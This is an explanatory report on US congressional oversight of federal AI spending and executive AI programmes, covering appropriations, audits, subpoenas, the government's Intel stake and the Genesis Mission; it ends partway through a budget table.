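# Legislative oversight of public AI spending and of central executive control over frontier AI

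## What does it mean for a legislature to oversee a government AI programme?

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of how the executive branch spends money, uses its powers and carries out the law. In the United States, committees of the House of Representatives and the Senate do most of this work, and a growing share of it concerns artificial intelligence. Federal agencies fund AI research and the computers it needs, and a federal centre tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government also holds shares in chip companies, and in October 2026 the White House announced a task force on AI. Some people want to put decisions about frontier AI under one public authority. Whether that would be wise depends partly on how much a legislature could find out about the authority and which of its actions the legislature could stop.

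The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes the tools available to Congress. Most of them only produce information. To stop a programme, Congress nearly always has to pass a new law or decline to fund it.

### One programme, from authorisation to audit

Suppose a senator wants the Department of Energy to spend $500 million a year on computing time for university scientists who train AI models. The first step is an authorisation, a law that creates the programme and sets its purpose, usually without supplying any money. It may cap what Congress can later provide, and it may expire after a few years. An expiry date helps the committee in charge, because officials who need their authority renewed have a reason to answer questions. In hearings on the bill, members learn what the department intends. They can stop the programme by letting the bill die,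 but only if the department needs the bill, and often it doesn't. A president can start a programme by executive order, using an agency's existing powers and funds. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, began this way in November 2025. A programme can also continue after its authorisation expires. Congress funds so many activities without a current authorisation that the Congressional Budget Office publishes a list every year.

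The president then submits a budget request, which proposes a sum for the coming year but is not binding. Subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees call in agency heads to defend the request and may ask about anything in the agency's record.

Congress has most control through the appropriation. Under the Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without one. An appropriations act sets the purpose, the amount and the period in which the agency may commit the money, and it can limit how far officials may shift funds to other uses. It can also attach conditions. Congress could forbid the department to spend any of the $500 million on computing time for commercial companies, or require it to notify Congress of every large contract and then wait 30 days before signing. The Supreme Court has accepted such notify-and-wait rules. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it rejected the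 legislative veto, under which a committee or a single chamber could block an executive action without passing a law. Congress has nonetheless enacted hundreds of these vetoes since, according to the Congressional Research Service, mostly for the benefit of the Appropriations Committees. Agencies have a practical reason to respect them, because the same committees write next year's budget. For the same reason, agencies pay attention to instructions in committee reports, which have no legal force.

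One weakness of conditions on funds is that they must become law, so the president must sign them or Congress must override a veto. In practice, Congress puts them in large spending bills that neither side wants to lose. When those bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running mostly at last year's level, so a new programme normally has to wait.

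Once the department starts spending, Congress depends on what the department discloses. A public website, USAspending.gov, lists most federal grants, loans and contracts. Congress also writes reporting requirements into law, such as an annual list of who received computing time or a notice within days of a security breach. The Congressional Research Service counted 3,359 such requirements in the laws of the 2017–2018 Congress, and it is unclear who reads all the resulting reports. If a report reveals a problem, the committee can complain, threaten next year's money or seek a new law, but it cannot itself order the department to stop.

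A president may also refuse to spend what Congress has provided, which is known as impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a message proposing a rescission, and may then withhold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session. Unless Congress passes a law agreeing to the cancellation in that time, the administration must release the funds. A president who only wants to delay spending must report that too. The delay may not run past the end of the fiscal year, and it is allowed only for narrow reasons, such as providing for contingencies or saving money through greater efficiency, and not because the president dislikes the programme. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports violations and can sue to have the money released. Much federal money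 expires on 30 September, so if a president proposes a cancellation in late August, the money can expire before the 45 days are up, even if Congress opposes the cancellation. The Trump administration used this manoeuvre on foreign aid in August 2025, and GAO regards it as illegal.

The last step is audit. GAO examines whether a programme meets its goals, whether its financial controls work, whether it complies with the law and whether a cheaper design would work. A 2017 law confirmed that GAO can sue for an agency's records. Inspectors general do similar work from inside the agencies. They have direct access to records and can subpoena documents, but they have no power to correct the problems they find. They report twice a year, and the agency head must send each report to Congress unaltered within 30 days. The limit is seven days for reports of "particularly serious or flagrant problems".

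The independence of inspectors general has limits that matter for AI. The heads of eight agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, may halt an inspector general's audit on national security grounds or for a few other reasons, generally with notice to Congress. The Secretary of Energy may withhold certain nuclear information from the department's inspector general. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but President Trump removed several in 2025 without notice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

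### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

Committees get most of their information by asking for it, in phone calls between staff, briefings and letters. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

A letter is only a request. Agencies answer because the person writing may control their budget, their legal powers or the confirmation of their leaders. A member of the minority party usually controls none of these and cannot issue a subpoena or convene an official hearing, so an agency that does not answer risks little beyond bad publicity.

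The minority has some ways to seek information, but they are weaker than they look. In the House, any member may introduce a resolution of inquiry asking the president or a department for facts. If the committee does not report it within 14 legislative days, any member can try to force it to the floor. Committees almost always report these resolutions in time, even ones they oppose, which keeps them off the floor. Even if a resolution passed, the executive would have no enforceable duty to reply. An older statute entitles any seven members of the House oversight committee, or five members of its Senate counterpart, to information from agencies. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue over a refusal, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case. The House has since required that the committee's chair be one of the seven, so the House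 minority can no longer use the statute alone. Minority senators are better placed because they can delay other Senate business until an agency responds. Any member can also ask GAO or an inspector general to look into a matter.

Hearings put officials on the public record, often under oath. The chair picks the subject and most of the witnesses, though House rules let the minority call some of its own. Committees can also have staff take depositions, which are sworn interviews held in private. These tend to suit technical subjects better than five-minute rounds of questions on camera.

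A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee can do this; other chairs need the senior minority member's consent or, typically, a committee vote. The change of control in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers, matters for AI oversight because members whose letters an agency could ignore in 2026 will be able to follow up with subpoenas.

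How effective the order is depends on who receives it. Wilfully refusing to comply is contempt of Congress, a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge an official who refuses on the sitting president's instructions. That protection can end when a new president takes office. In 2021 the department indicted Stephen Bannon, an adviser to former president Trump, for defying a House committee, after President Biden declined to support Trump's claim of privilege.

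A chamber can instead ask a court to order compliance, but this is slow. The House's suit to obtain testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, led to three appeals court rulings in 2020 alone. It ended in a settlement in May 2021, after the president McGahn served had left office. A chamber can also have its own officers arrest a witness, but neither chamber has used this power since the 1930s.

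So an official with the president's backing can defy a subpoena for a long time. But defying a subpoena has worse consequences than ignoring a letter, because the official needs lawyers, could be prosecuted under a later administration, and faces a public contempt vote. In a 1990s investigation of the White House Travel Office, the administration handed over disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt. The executives of a private AI company are in a weaker position than such an official, since they are not carrying out a president's orders and cannot count on a friendly Justice Department.

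### The legal basis and its limits

The Constitution does not mention a congressional power to investigate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court derived one from Congress's power to make laws. A Senate committee was investigating why the attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal, and it demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court held that the Senate was in effect putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that Congress could legislate on how the Justice Department did its work and that information about that work would help it do so, and it presumed that the Senate wanted the testimony for that purpose. By that standard, Congress may ask almost any question about how an agency runs an AI programme.

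*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set limits on Congress's power to investigate. The Court again called the power broad and said it covers inquiries into corruption, inefficiency and waste in federal departments. But it overturned a witness's contempt conviction on due process grounds and held that Congress has no general authority to expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. Committees must make clear how their questions relate to the subject of the inquiry. They must also keep to the subjects their chamber has assigned them. Because those assignments are by topic and seldom by agency, several committees can claim authority to oversee the same AI programme.

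In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed a sitting president's personal financial records from banks and an accounting firm. The Supreme Court told judges to scrutinise such subpoenas more closely by asking whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a rule for presidential records that does not change ordinary oversight of agencies. Whether the rule covers a president's official papers as well as personal ones is unsettled, and oversight of a body run from the White House would be a natural test.

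Executive privilege is the executive's claim that it may withhold some information from Congress, chiefly presidential communications, internal deliberations, and military or diplomatic secrets. Courts weigh the claim against a congressional committee's need for the information. They defer most to claims about military or diplomatic secrets and much less to claims about an agency's internal deliberations.

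With AI, officials are likely to cite two other grounds for refusal. The first is that the material is classified. Classification probably gives them no legal basis for withholding information from Congress, but the executive branch claims the final say on which members have a "need to know", and congressional staff must obtain security clearances. The second is that test results contain a company's trade secrets. Agencies often cite the Trade Secrets Act to justify withholding such information, though the Congressional Research Service found nothing in the Act's history to suggest that its drafters meant it to apply to Congress.

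### Police patrols and fire alarms

No committee can examine everything an agency does. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides oversight into two strategies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agency activity on its own initiative to find and deter violations, as in annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, then acts on their complaints. Patrols take a lot of staff time and money, since staff must read documents, commission studies and visit sites. Alarms shift much of that work to people with their own reasons to do it. On this view, a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may be relying on alarms, which require less effort from it.

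Alarms work when the people harmed can see the harm. In 2014 press reports and an inspector general's inquiry revealed that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals, and Congress investigated and passed a law. A university refused computing time by the imaginary programme above would also complain. But if government testers miss a dangerous ability in a model, outsiders may not know until something goes wrong, so the alarm has to come from employees. Statutes going back to 1912 protect federal workers who take information to Congress, and a recurring provision in spending laws cuts off the salary of any official who tries to stop them. Where even employees might not notice a fault, the legislature has to rely on patrols, which need staff who understand the subject.

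Scholars disagree about how well Congress oversees agencies. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects what agencies do and that scholars underrate it, but also that Congress is badly designed to provide it.

### Four kinds of AI programme

How well these tools work depends on what the executive is doing. They work best for research funding, because grants and computer purchases need regular appropriations and leave a trail of contracts that auditors can follow, but judging whether the research was any good takes expertise.

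**Model testing** costs little by comparison. In the United States, CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this testing. Congress needs to know which models the centre tested, how thoroughly it tested them and what happened after a bad result. The centre's budget shows none of this, and cutting it would stop the tests while the models stayed on sale. Reporting requirements and technically competent audits are therefore better oversight tools than control of the budget.

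A **shareholding** makes the government part owner of a company. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted grants already promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about ten per cent, so it needed no new vote in Congress to buy the shares. Once the government owns shares, the legislature may have no further spending to approve, and officials can press the company's managers in conversations that leave no contract to audit.

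A **coordinating task force** may spend almost nothing, since its staff can come on loan from other agencies and it exerts influence by telling those agencies what to do. The Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026 and led by the Director of National Intelligence, is a task force of this kind. When a president creates such a body by order, Congress has no authorisation that it can let expire and little money that it can withhold. The papers Congress most wants to see are likely to be classified or to be advice to the president.

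## Can Congress find out how much public money goes into AI?

Congress can find parts of the answer, but no published figure covers all federal AI spending, and the partial totals differ widely. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), a yearly White House report to Congress, puts the president's request for AI research at $2.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 and found $7.2 billion committed to AI contracts, with a potential value of $91.8 billion. Defence Blog, a military news site, found one line in the Pentagon's budget request larger than the entire $2.8 billion research request. Agencies also keep lists of their AI uses, and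 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024.

Adding these numbers would not give a valid total, because they cover different years and activities, and some of the same money may appear in more than one.

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, research supplement | Research and development at civilian and defence agencies | Purchases of finished AI products; research by intelligence agencies |
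| Defence budget lines, as reported by Defence Blog | Programmes that the budget identifies as AI | AI inside weapons and other programmes; classified programmes |
| Contract data, as analysed by Denford and colleagues | Contracts whose description mentions AI | AI bought under other descriptions; grants; work by government staff |
| Agency lists, as counted by GAO | Current and planned uses | Cost; the Defense Department; classified and sensitive uses |

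### Why the figures disagree

Agencies report their own AI research spending, and one agency can produce two very different totals. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, put its AI funding at $655 million, by its own count 3 per cent more than in 2024. The research supplement puts NSF's AI funding for 2026 at $517 million, 37 per cent less than the supplement's figure for 2024. A senator could therefore use official figures to argue either that the administration was proposing to cut AI research at NSF or that it wasn't.

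The supplement's $2.8 billion has two parts. About $1.8 billion is for research mainly about AI. The remaining $1.0 billion is the agencies' estimate of how much of their other computing research, in fields such as robotics and data management, also advances AI. More than half of that $1.0 billion comes from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The institutes attributed about 40 per cent of their data management research to AI each year from 2024 to 2026, and their percentages for other fields barely changed, even though the request for 2026 was far smaller. This suggests that they applied a fixed formula rather than reviewing their projects each year.

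Computers are also hard to classify. The Energy Department requested $745 million for high-capability computing systems and applications in 2026, and counted only $75 million of that as AI. Its AI total for the year, including its nuclear weapons arm, was $531 million. For fiscal year 2027, Government Executive (2026) reported a request of $1.2 billion for AI across the department, part of it for seven AI supercomputers. Some of the apparent doubling may be real growth, and some may come from applying the AI label to machines the department would once have called scientific computers. The published totals do not show how much comes from each.

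The supplement also arrives late. The president sent the 2026 budget to Congress in May 2025, but the National Science and Technology Council didn't publish the AI breakdown until May 2026, seven months into the fiscal year it describes. By then Congress had nearly finished with that year's money and was working on the next year's. The 2026 figures were still requests, and the council warned that final spending might differ. The supplement's estimate for 2025, on the same basis, was $4.2 billion, so the request implied a cut of about a third. The council said the fall across computing research was partly because actual spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields.

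Much of the AI that agencies buy is built into other products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes software that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, bought to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment. The vendor had added a chatbot that nobody in the agency had asked for. The Department of Veterans Affairs also bought medical software with AI built in. When an agency pays one price for such a package, anyone reporting the cost of the AI would have to guess.

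Secrecy accounts for another gap. The research supplement lists the National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, as participants, but its tables give no separate figures for either. Most agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department does not have to. To choose four military purchases for its 2026 audit, GAO had to go through a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities with department officials. Some members of Congress can see classified budgets behind closed doors, but they cannot include the sums in a public total, and outside experts cannot check the figures.

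### Defence budgets and contract ceilings

Secrecy matters so much because most publicly visible AI contracting is military. Denford and colleagues attribute almost 99 per cent of the potential value of AI contracts to the Defense Department. The next largest buyer, the Department of Health and Human Services, had contracts worth at most $138 million.

Those figures need care because potential value is the most the government could order under a contract, including options it may never use. Obligations, the sums the government has legally committed, came to only about 8 per cent of potential value. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements add $800 million to total potential value even if the department orders little more than a few trials. Denford and colleagues sometimes describe potential value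 as federal AI spending, but obligations are a much better guide to that spending.

The obligated sum is also an imperfect measure of AI spending. The analysis covers contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, so it misses AI bought under another name and includes the full value of contracts in which AI is a small part. Obligations rose more than tenfold from the previous batch of contracts, but that batch covered about 20 months and the new one covers 30. Vendors and officials may also have become more eager to put "AI" in a description. Many of the contracts had no industry code, which makes it hard to tell what kind of work the government was paying for.

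Budget lines are more precise, but they show only what someone has chosen to label as AI. The line that Defence Blog found, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", is a $4.2 billion request for fiscal year 2027 and had no money in 2025 or 2026. The administration asked for all of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reports that $350 billion of the defence request would avoid the 60-vote threshold this way. Money provided through reconciliation also falls outside the annual spending bills, where the Appropriations Committees normally attach their conditions. Congress had already funded AI this way once, in the reconciliation law of July 2025, which according to GAO provided about $1.7 billion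 for AI across the government.

Small programmes can be much easier to follow. In a budget presentation for 2027, NIST proposed raising the budget of the federal testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, from $11 million to $28 million. A member of Congress can immediately see and question that increase, although it is less than half a per cent of the new Pentagon line.

### What GAO's audits found

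GAO has tried to look beyond the published figures by examining first the lists of AI uses and then contracts. For its July 2025 report, it chose 12 agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It reviewed the lists that 11 of them had sent to the White House budget office, looked for duplicate and missing entries, and asked the agencies which uses were generative. The twelfth, the Defense Department, is exempt from submitting a list. Total reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative uses rose from 32 to 282.

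GAO judged the lists reliable enough for a general overview, and they show that agencies' interest in AI was growing quickly. But they are a poor guide even to how much AI agencies use. Of the 282 generative uses, 84 had only a written purpose and some requirements, and another 75 were still being bought or developed. Counts can also fall without any change in activity. Officials at the Energy Department and NASA told GAO that their totals dropped because new guidance had clarified the definition of research and development. Some agencies also report badly. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published the required information.

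A count of AI uses does not measure spending, because each use counts once, whatever its price. For example, the Army wanted AI to help aim the weapons of its XM-30 combat vehicle and was offered it for licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Fees for the whole fleet would have exceeded $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. Army officials rejected the offer, but if they had accepted it, the system would have counted as one use, as an office chatbot does.

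That example comes from GAO's April 2026 audit, its closest look so far at how agencies buy AI. Over 18 months, auditors studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO picked the 13 for variety, so they do not represent federal purchasing as a whole. But officials at all five agencies it interviewed, including the Commerce Department, said that AI costs were hard to understand. Staff on the Army's Project Linchpin said buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure needed to keep it running. A congressional committee has little chance of predicting these costs from outside if the officials who sign the contracts cannot.

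The audit also found weaknesses in how agencies supervise the work they pay for. The military first funded Maven, which analyses imagery to identify potential targets for human review, without well-defined requirements. Officials said they had no way at the time to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they have since added performance measures. The military gets some AI through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. These agreements can attract companies that would not otherwise work for the government, but they do not always include the usual clauses letting officials examine a contractor's costs.

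Agencies also fail to learn from one another's purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 because the improvement it offered did not justify the extra cost. The department never recorded what it had learned, although it was buying other AI tools for the same purpose. GAO recommended that the four agencies start recording and sharing such lessons, and all four agreed. That should help them buy better, but none of the recommendations would give Congress a spending total.

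Committees could ask agencies for their costs directly. The House Oversight Committee's June 2025 hearing, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took testimony from two company founders, the head of a policy organisation, a think-tank researcher and a Harvard lecturer. None was a serving agency official who could have been made to account for a budget. The chair opened by calling AI a bipartisan topic for the committee. Early in the hearing, Democrats moved to subpoena Elon Musk over his team's handling of government data, including its reported use of AI, and a Republican member responded with a motion to set the request aside without debate.

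### How Intel's grants became shares

Even a perfect record of contracts would miss some public support for technology companies. Under a deal in August 2025, for example, the government gave Intel billions of dollars on new terms without a new appropriation.

The money came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, in which Congress provided $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel about $7.9 billion, to be paid as the company reached agreed construction milestones. The Defense Department awarded roughly $3 billion more under the Secure Enclave programme, to secure a supply of advanced chips for national security. By summer 2025 Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio factory and was planning layoffs elsewhere. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, thought it plausible that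 the company could not meet its commitments. If so, the law allowed the government to take money back.

Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that Commerce agreed to release the remaining $5.7 billion of Intel's award "as promptly as practicable" and freed the company from the milestones. Intel's $3.2 billion Secure Enclave award kept its own conditions. In return for the combined $8.9 billion, the government received 9.9 per cent of the company and the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel ceased to own at least 51 per cent of its chip manufacturing business.

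The government got a good price. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that the government would receive 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, on a day when the stock closed at $24.80. At that market price, the stake was worth about $10.7 billion. But the public gave up the link between payment and construction. Under the original award, money for an unfinished factory stayed unpaid, and officials or auditors could check progress against a schedule. The deal removed most of that leverage.

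### The legal argument

The administration did not publish a detailed legal justification, but Harrell reconstructed the likely one from two laws. The CHIPS Act lets Commerce provide "financial assistance" to chip companies, and the act that funded it lets the department enter into contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. Neither law mentions shares or forbids them. Officials would have to treat an investment as a form of financial assistance, a reading Harrell called expansive but not implausible. A 1945 law restricts agencies from acquiring corporations to act on the government's behalf, but the concern is mainly about majority ownership, and this stake is under 10 per cent.

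The argument against the deal is that it departed from what Congress meant to fund. The act provides assistance "to incentivize investment in facilities and equipment in the United States", and the deal relaxed the obligation to build them. During the debate in 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring Commerce to take shares or similar rights from companies that received grants, but the Senate never adopted it. Opponents of the stake can cite this as evidence that Congress did not want public ownership, though a senator could have opposed compulsory shares, or the amendment's other restrictions, and still been content to leave the choice to Commerce. Harrell thought the deal probably complied with the letter of the law but appeared to violate its spirit.

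Earlier federal shareholdings usually had clearer backing. The government took stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009 under a programme that Congress had authorised and given an end date. In 1952, President Truman seized steel mills without the owners' consent or a law allowing it. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Intel agreed to its deal, so it had little reason to sue, and Harrell warned that Congress should not wait for the courts to set limits.

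Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued in March 2026 over the US government's acquisition of a 10% stake in the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), Paisner calls the acquisition illegal and "extortionary", and the Commerce Department had the case moved from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April. Intel had warned investors that a court, Congress or the administration might void the arrangement.

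### What Congress was told, and how it reacted

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee in June 2025 that some CHIPS awards could be improved, and that federal money equal to "4% or less" of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". The later Intel deal instead gave the government shares in exchange for the award. Congress had provided the money, but when the Congressional Research Service explained the deal to Congress almost a year later, it took the key terms from Intel's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which any listed company's investors are entitled to see.

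Lutnick defended the stake as a better bargain for taxpayers. *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that, days before the announcement, he criticised the original law for giving chipmakers subsidies with no return. He said the government was "just converting" a grant from the Biden years and would not take governance or voting rights. Under the final terms, the government has no board seat and must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. This limits its formal power, but it can also exert influence in other ways. President Trump had called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, shortly before Tan agreed to the deal.

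The government's Intel shares were worth about $36 billion by April 2026, a paper gain of almost $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). This is strong evidence against the fear that the public would lose its money, though the gain could shrink before the government sells. It does not show that the deal was lawful or that Intel will build the factories.

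Reactions in Congress crossed party lines. Sanders supported the Intel stake, while Republicans were divided. Fox Business' *Republicans clash over Trump's Intel stake* quoted Senator Rand Paul calling it "a step toward socialism" and Representative Don Bacon comparing it to what Beijing and Moscow do, but another lawmaker thought it common sense for taxpayers to get shares for their money. In a letter to the Commerce Department posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, critics noted that Trump had long condemned the CHIPS Act as waste and accused him of making "fantastical claims" about the deal.

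Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, has made the sharpest legal objection to this use of the CHIPS Act. In May 2026 Commerce announced plans to give $2 billion from the act to nine quantum technology companies. Lofgren called the plan illegal because Congress had provided the money for microelectronics research, and said the record was "quite clear" that Congress had not wanted the government to take equity (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026). Her objection about the purpose of the money is the stronger one, because an agency may not spend money appropriated for one purpose on another. Her objection to equity is more open to argument because the law does not mention shares.

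### Later shareholdings

The Intel deal was one of about 30 by 2026, in companies ranging from Westinghouse to obscure start-ups, according to *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by a former assistant secretary of defence. The Defense Department has set up an Economic Defense Unit to arrange deals worth up to $200 billion. The former official supports public stakes in industries that matter for national security, but objects that the administration has disclosed little about how it structures the deals. Congress has explicitly authorised only a handful of agencies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, to buy shares.

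Lofgren (2026) wrote to Lutnick in March 2026 that most of what was public about the terms of Commerce's proposed stake in USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, had come from the company. Commerce had signed a non-binding letter of intent in January to provide $277 million in direct funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for shares. One of the company's filings disclosed that Commerce would keep its full stake even if it later withdrew its entire investment. According to *US House Democrat blasts Commerce’s ‘highly concerning’ $1.6B USA Rare Earth deal*, the company depended on raising $1.5 billion privately through Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. Lofgren argued that this gave Lutnick a chance to favour his sons' business.

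Lofgren could find these terms because USA Rare Earth is a listed company and must tell investors about its risks. A private start-up has no such duty, so a similar deal with one might leave no public account. As a member of the minority, she could ask for the agreement and the correspondence behind it but could not subpoena them.

Congress can also set conditions when it renews expiring laws. The Defense Production Act, which lets presidents support industries needed for national defence, was one of the administration's main justifications for its share purchases, including a planned 15 per cent stake in the mining company MP Materials. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, in 2026 Congress was considering an update that would formally let the president take stakes in companies. Members could use such a bill to require prompt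 disclosure, rules against conflicts of interest, and a date for selling the shares.

### The dispute over loans for AI companies

Loans and guarantees can put far more public money at risk than the budget shows. Since 1990, federal budgets have recorded them at their estimated long-term cost. If officials guarantee $10 billion of a company's borrowing and expect to lose 3 per cent, the budget shows $300 million, although the government has promised to cover the full $10 billion. An agency that already has lending authority, and money to cover the estimated cost, may not need another vote in Congress.

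This became an issue for AI developers in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's huge purchases of chips and data centres. She soon withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Senator Warren and other members of Congress still pressed for answers about federal loan support for the company.

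Their concern was reasonable even though both sides had denied any such plan. OpenAI had recently asked the administration to support extending the tax credit for chip factories, worth 35 per cent of eligible investment, to AI data centres. A tax credit needs no annual appropriation, and its cost appears as lost revenue, so a company can receive substantial public help without anyone calling it a bailout. Public assurances do not bind a later administration, or the same one in a financial crisis. If Congress wants to decide the matter itself, it can bar agencies by law from lending to AI developers or guaranteeing their debts without its specific approval.

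## What has Congress done with the Genesis Mission?

Congress has held hearings on the Genesis Mission. Its spending committees support the programme's aims but have declined to fund the office that the administration set up to run it. President Trump created the mission, which the Department of Energy leads, by executive order on 24 November 2025. A year later the mission had hundreds of research projects, but Congress had still not passed the department's full-year budget for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

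### What the order required

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the Energy Secretary responsible for building the American Science and Security Platform. This shared system links the department's supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that can carry out research tasks, and laboratories where robots run experiments. In materials research, for example, a model would predict which compounds have a useful property, automated equipment would make and measure them, and the results would improve the next predictions.

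The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. A list of available computers was due after 90 days, an initial choice of data and models after 120, and a review of robotic laboratories after 240. By day 270 (21 August 2026), the department had to "seek to demonstrate" a working version of the platform on at least one challenge, as far as appropriations allowed. The department had unveiled the platform by the mission's first anniversary, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

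The order supplied no money. It requires the Secretary to send a yearly progress report to the president, through the White House science adviser and the budget director, but not to Congress. The report must include the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships with companies, but it need not state the mission's cost. A committee that wants the report or the cost has to ask for it or require it by law.

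The mission is a government project to apply AI to science, not to build the most capable general-purpose model. The order calls for models of particular scientific domains, while companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading general models and contribute to the mission as partners. The administration's language can suggest otherwise. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and officials likened its scale to the Apollo programme, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025). The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" where the order has "artificial intelligence", though the work did not change.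 The department's supercomputers might one day help to train a large general model, but the order does not direct the department to do that.

### How the programme grew

The department began with 26 challenges and its 17 national laboratories. In February 2026 it set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and other organisations contribute expertise and tools. In March it offered $293 million to research teams and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. On 22 July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported more than 15 participating agencies. By November the department counted 20 agencies, 33 challenges and 297 projects at 369 institutions.

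The new partners' projects vary widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use health records, genetic data and the Energy Department's computers to detect disease earlier. NASA will apply AI to more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads, will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components.

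This breadth makes the mission harder to oversee. Congress funds the Energy Department through one annual spending bill, NSF and NIST through another, and Veterans Affairs through a third, so no single appropriations subcommittee is responsible for the whole cost. The weapons work is also subject to nuclear secrecy, which can limit even the department's inspector general.

### Four budget figures

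Four large sums appear in discussions of the mission's finances. They measure different things, and only one was a formal request to Congress for money.

| Sum | What it covers | New, redirected or in kind | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion (July 2026) | Agencies' research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities | Redirected from agency budgets, and partly in kind | The administration; Congress did not vote on the package |
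| About $2.5 billion (November 2026) | Computing credits, AI tools and access to models | In kind | The companies that offered it |
| $1.2 billion (April 2026) | The president's request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | Redirected from unspent infrastructure money | Nobody in Congress; appropriators in both chambers turned it down |
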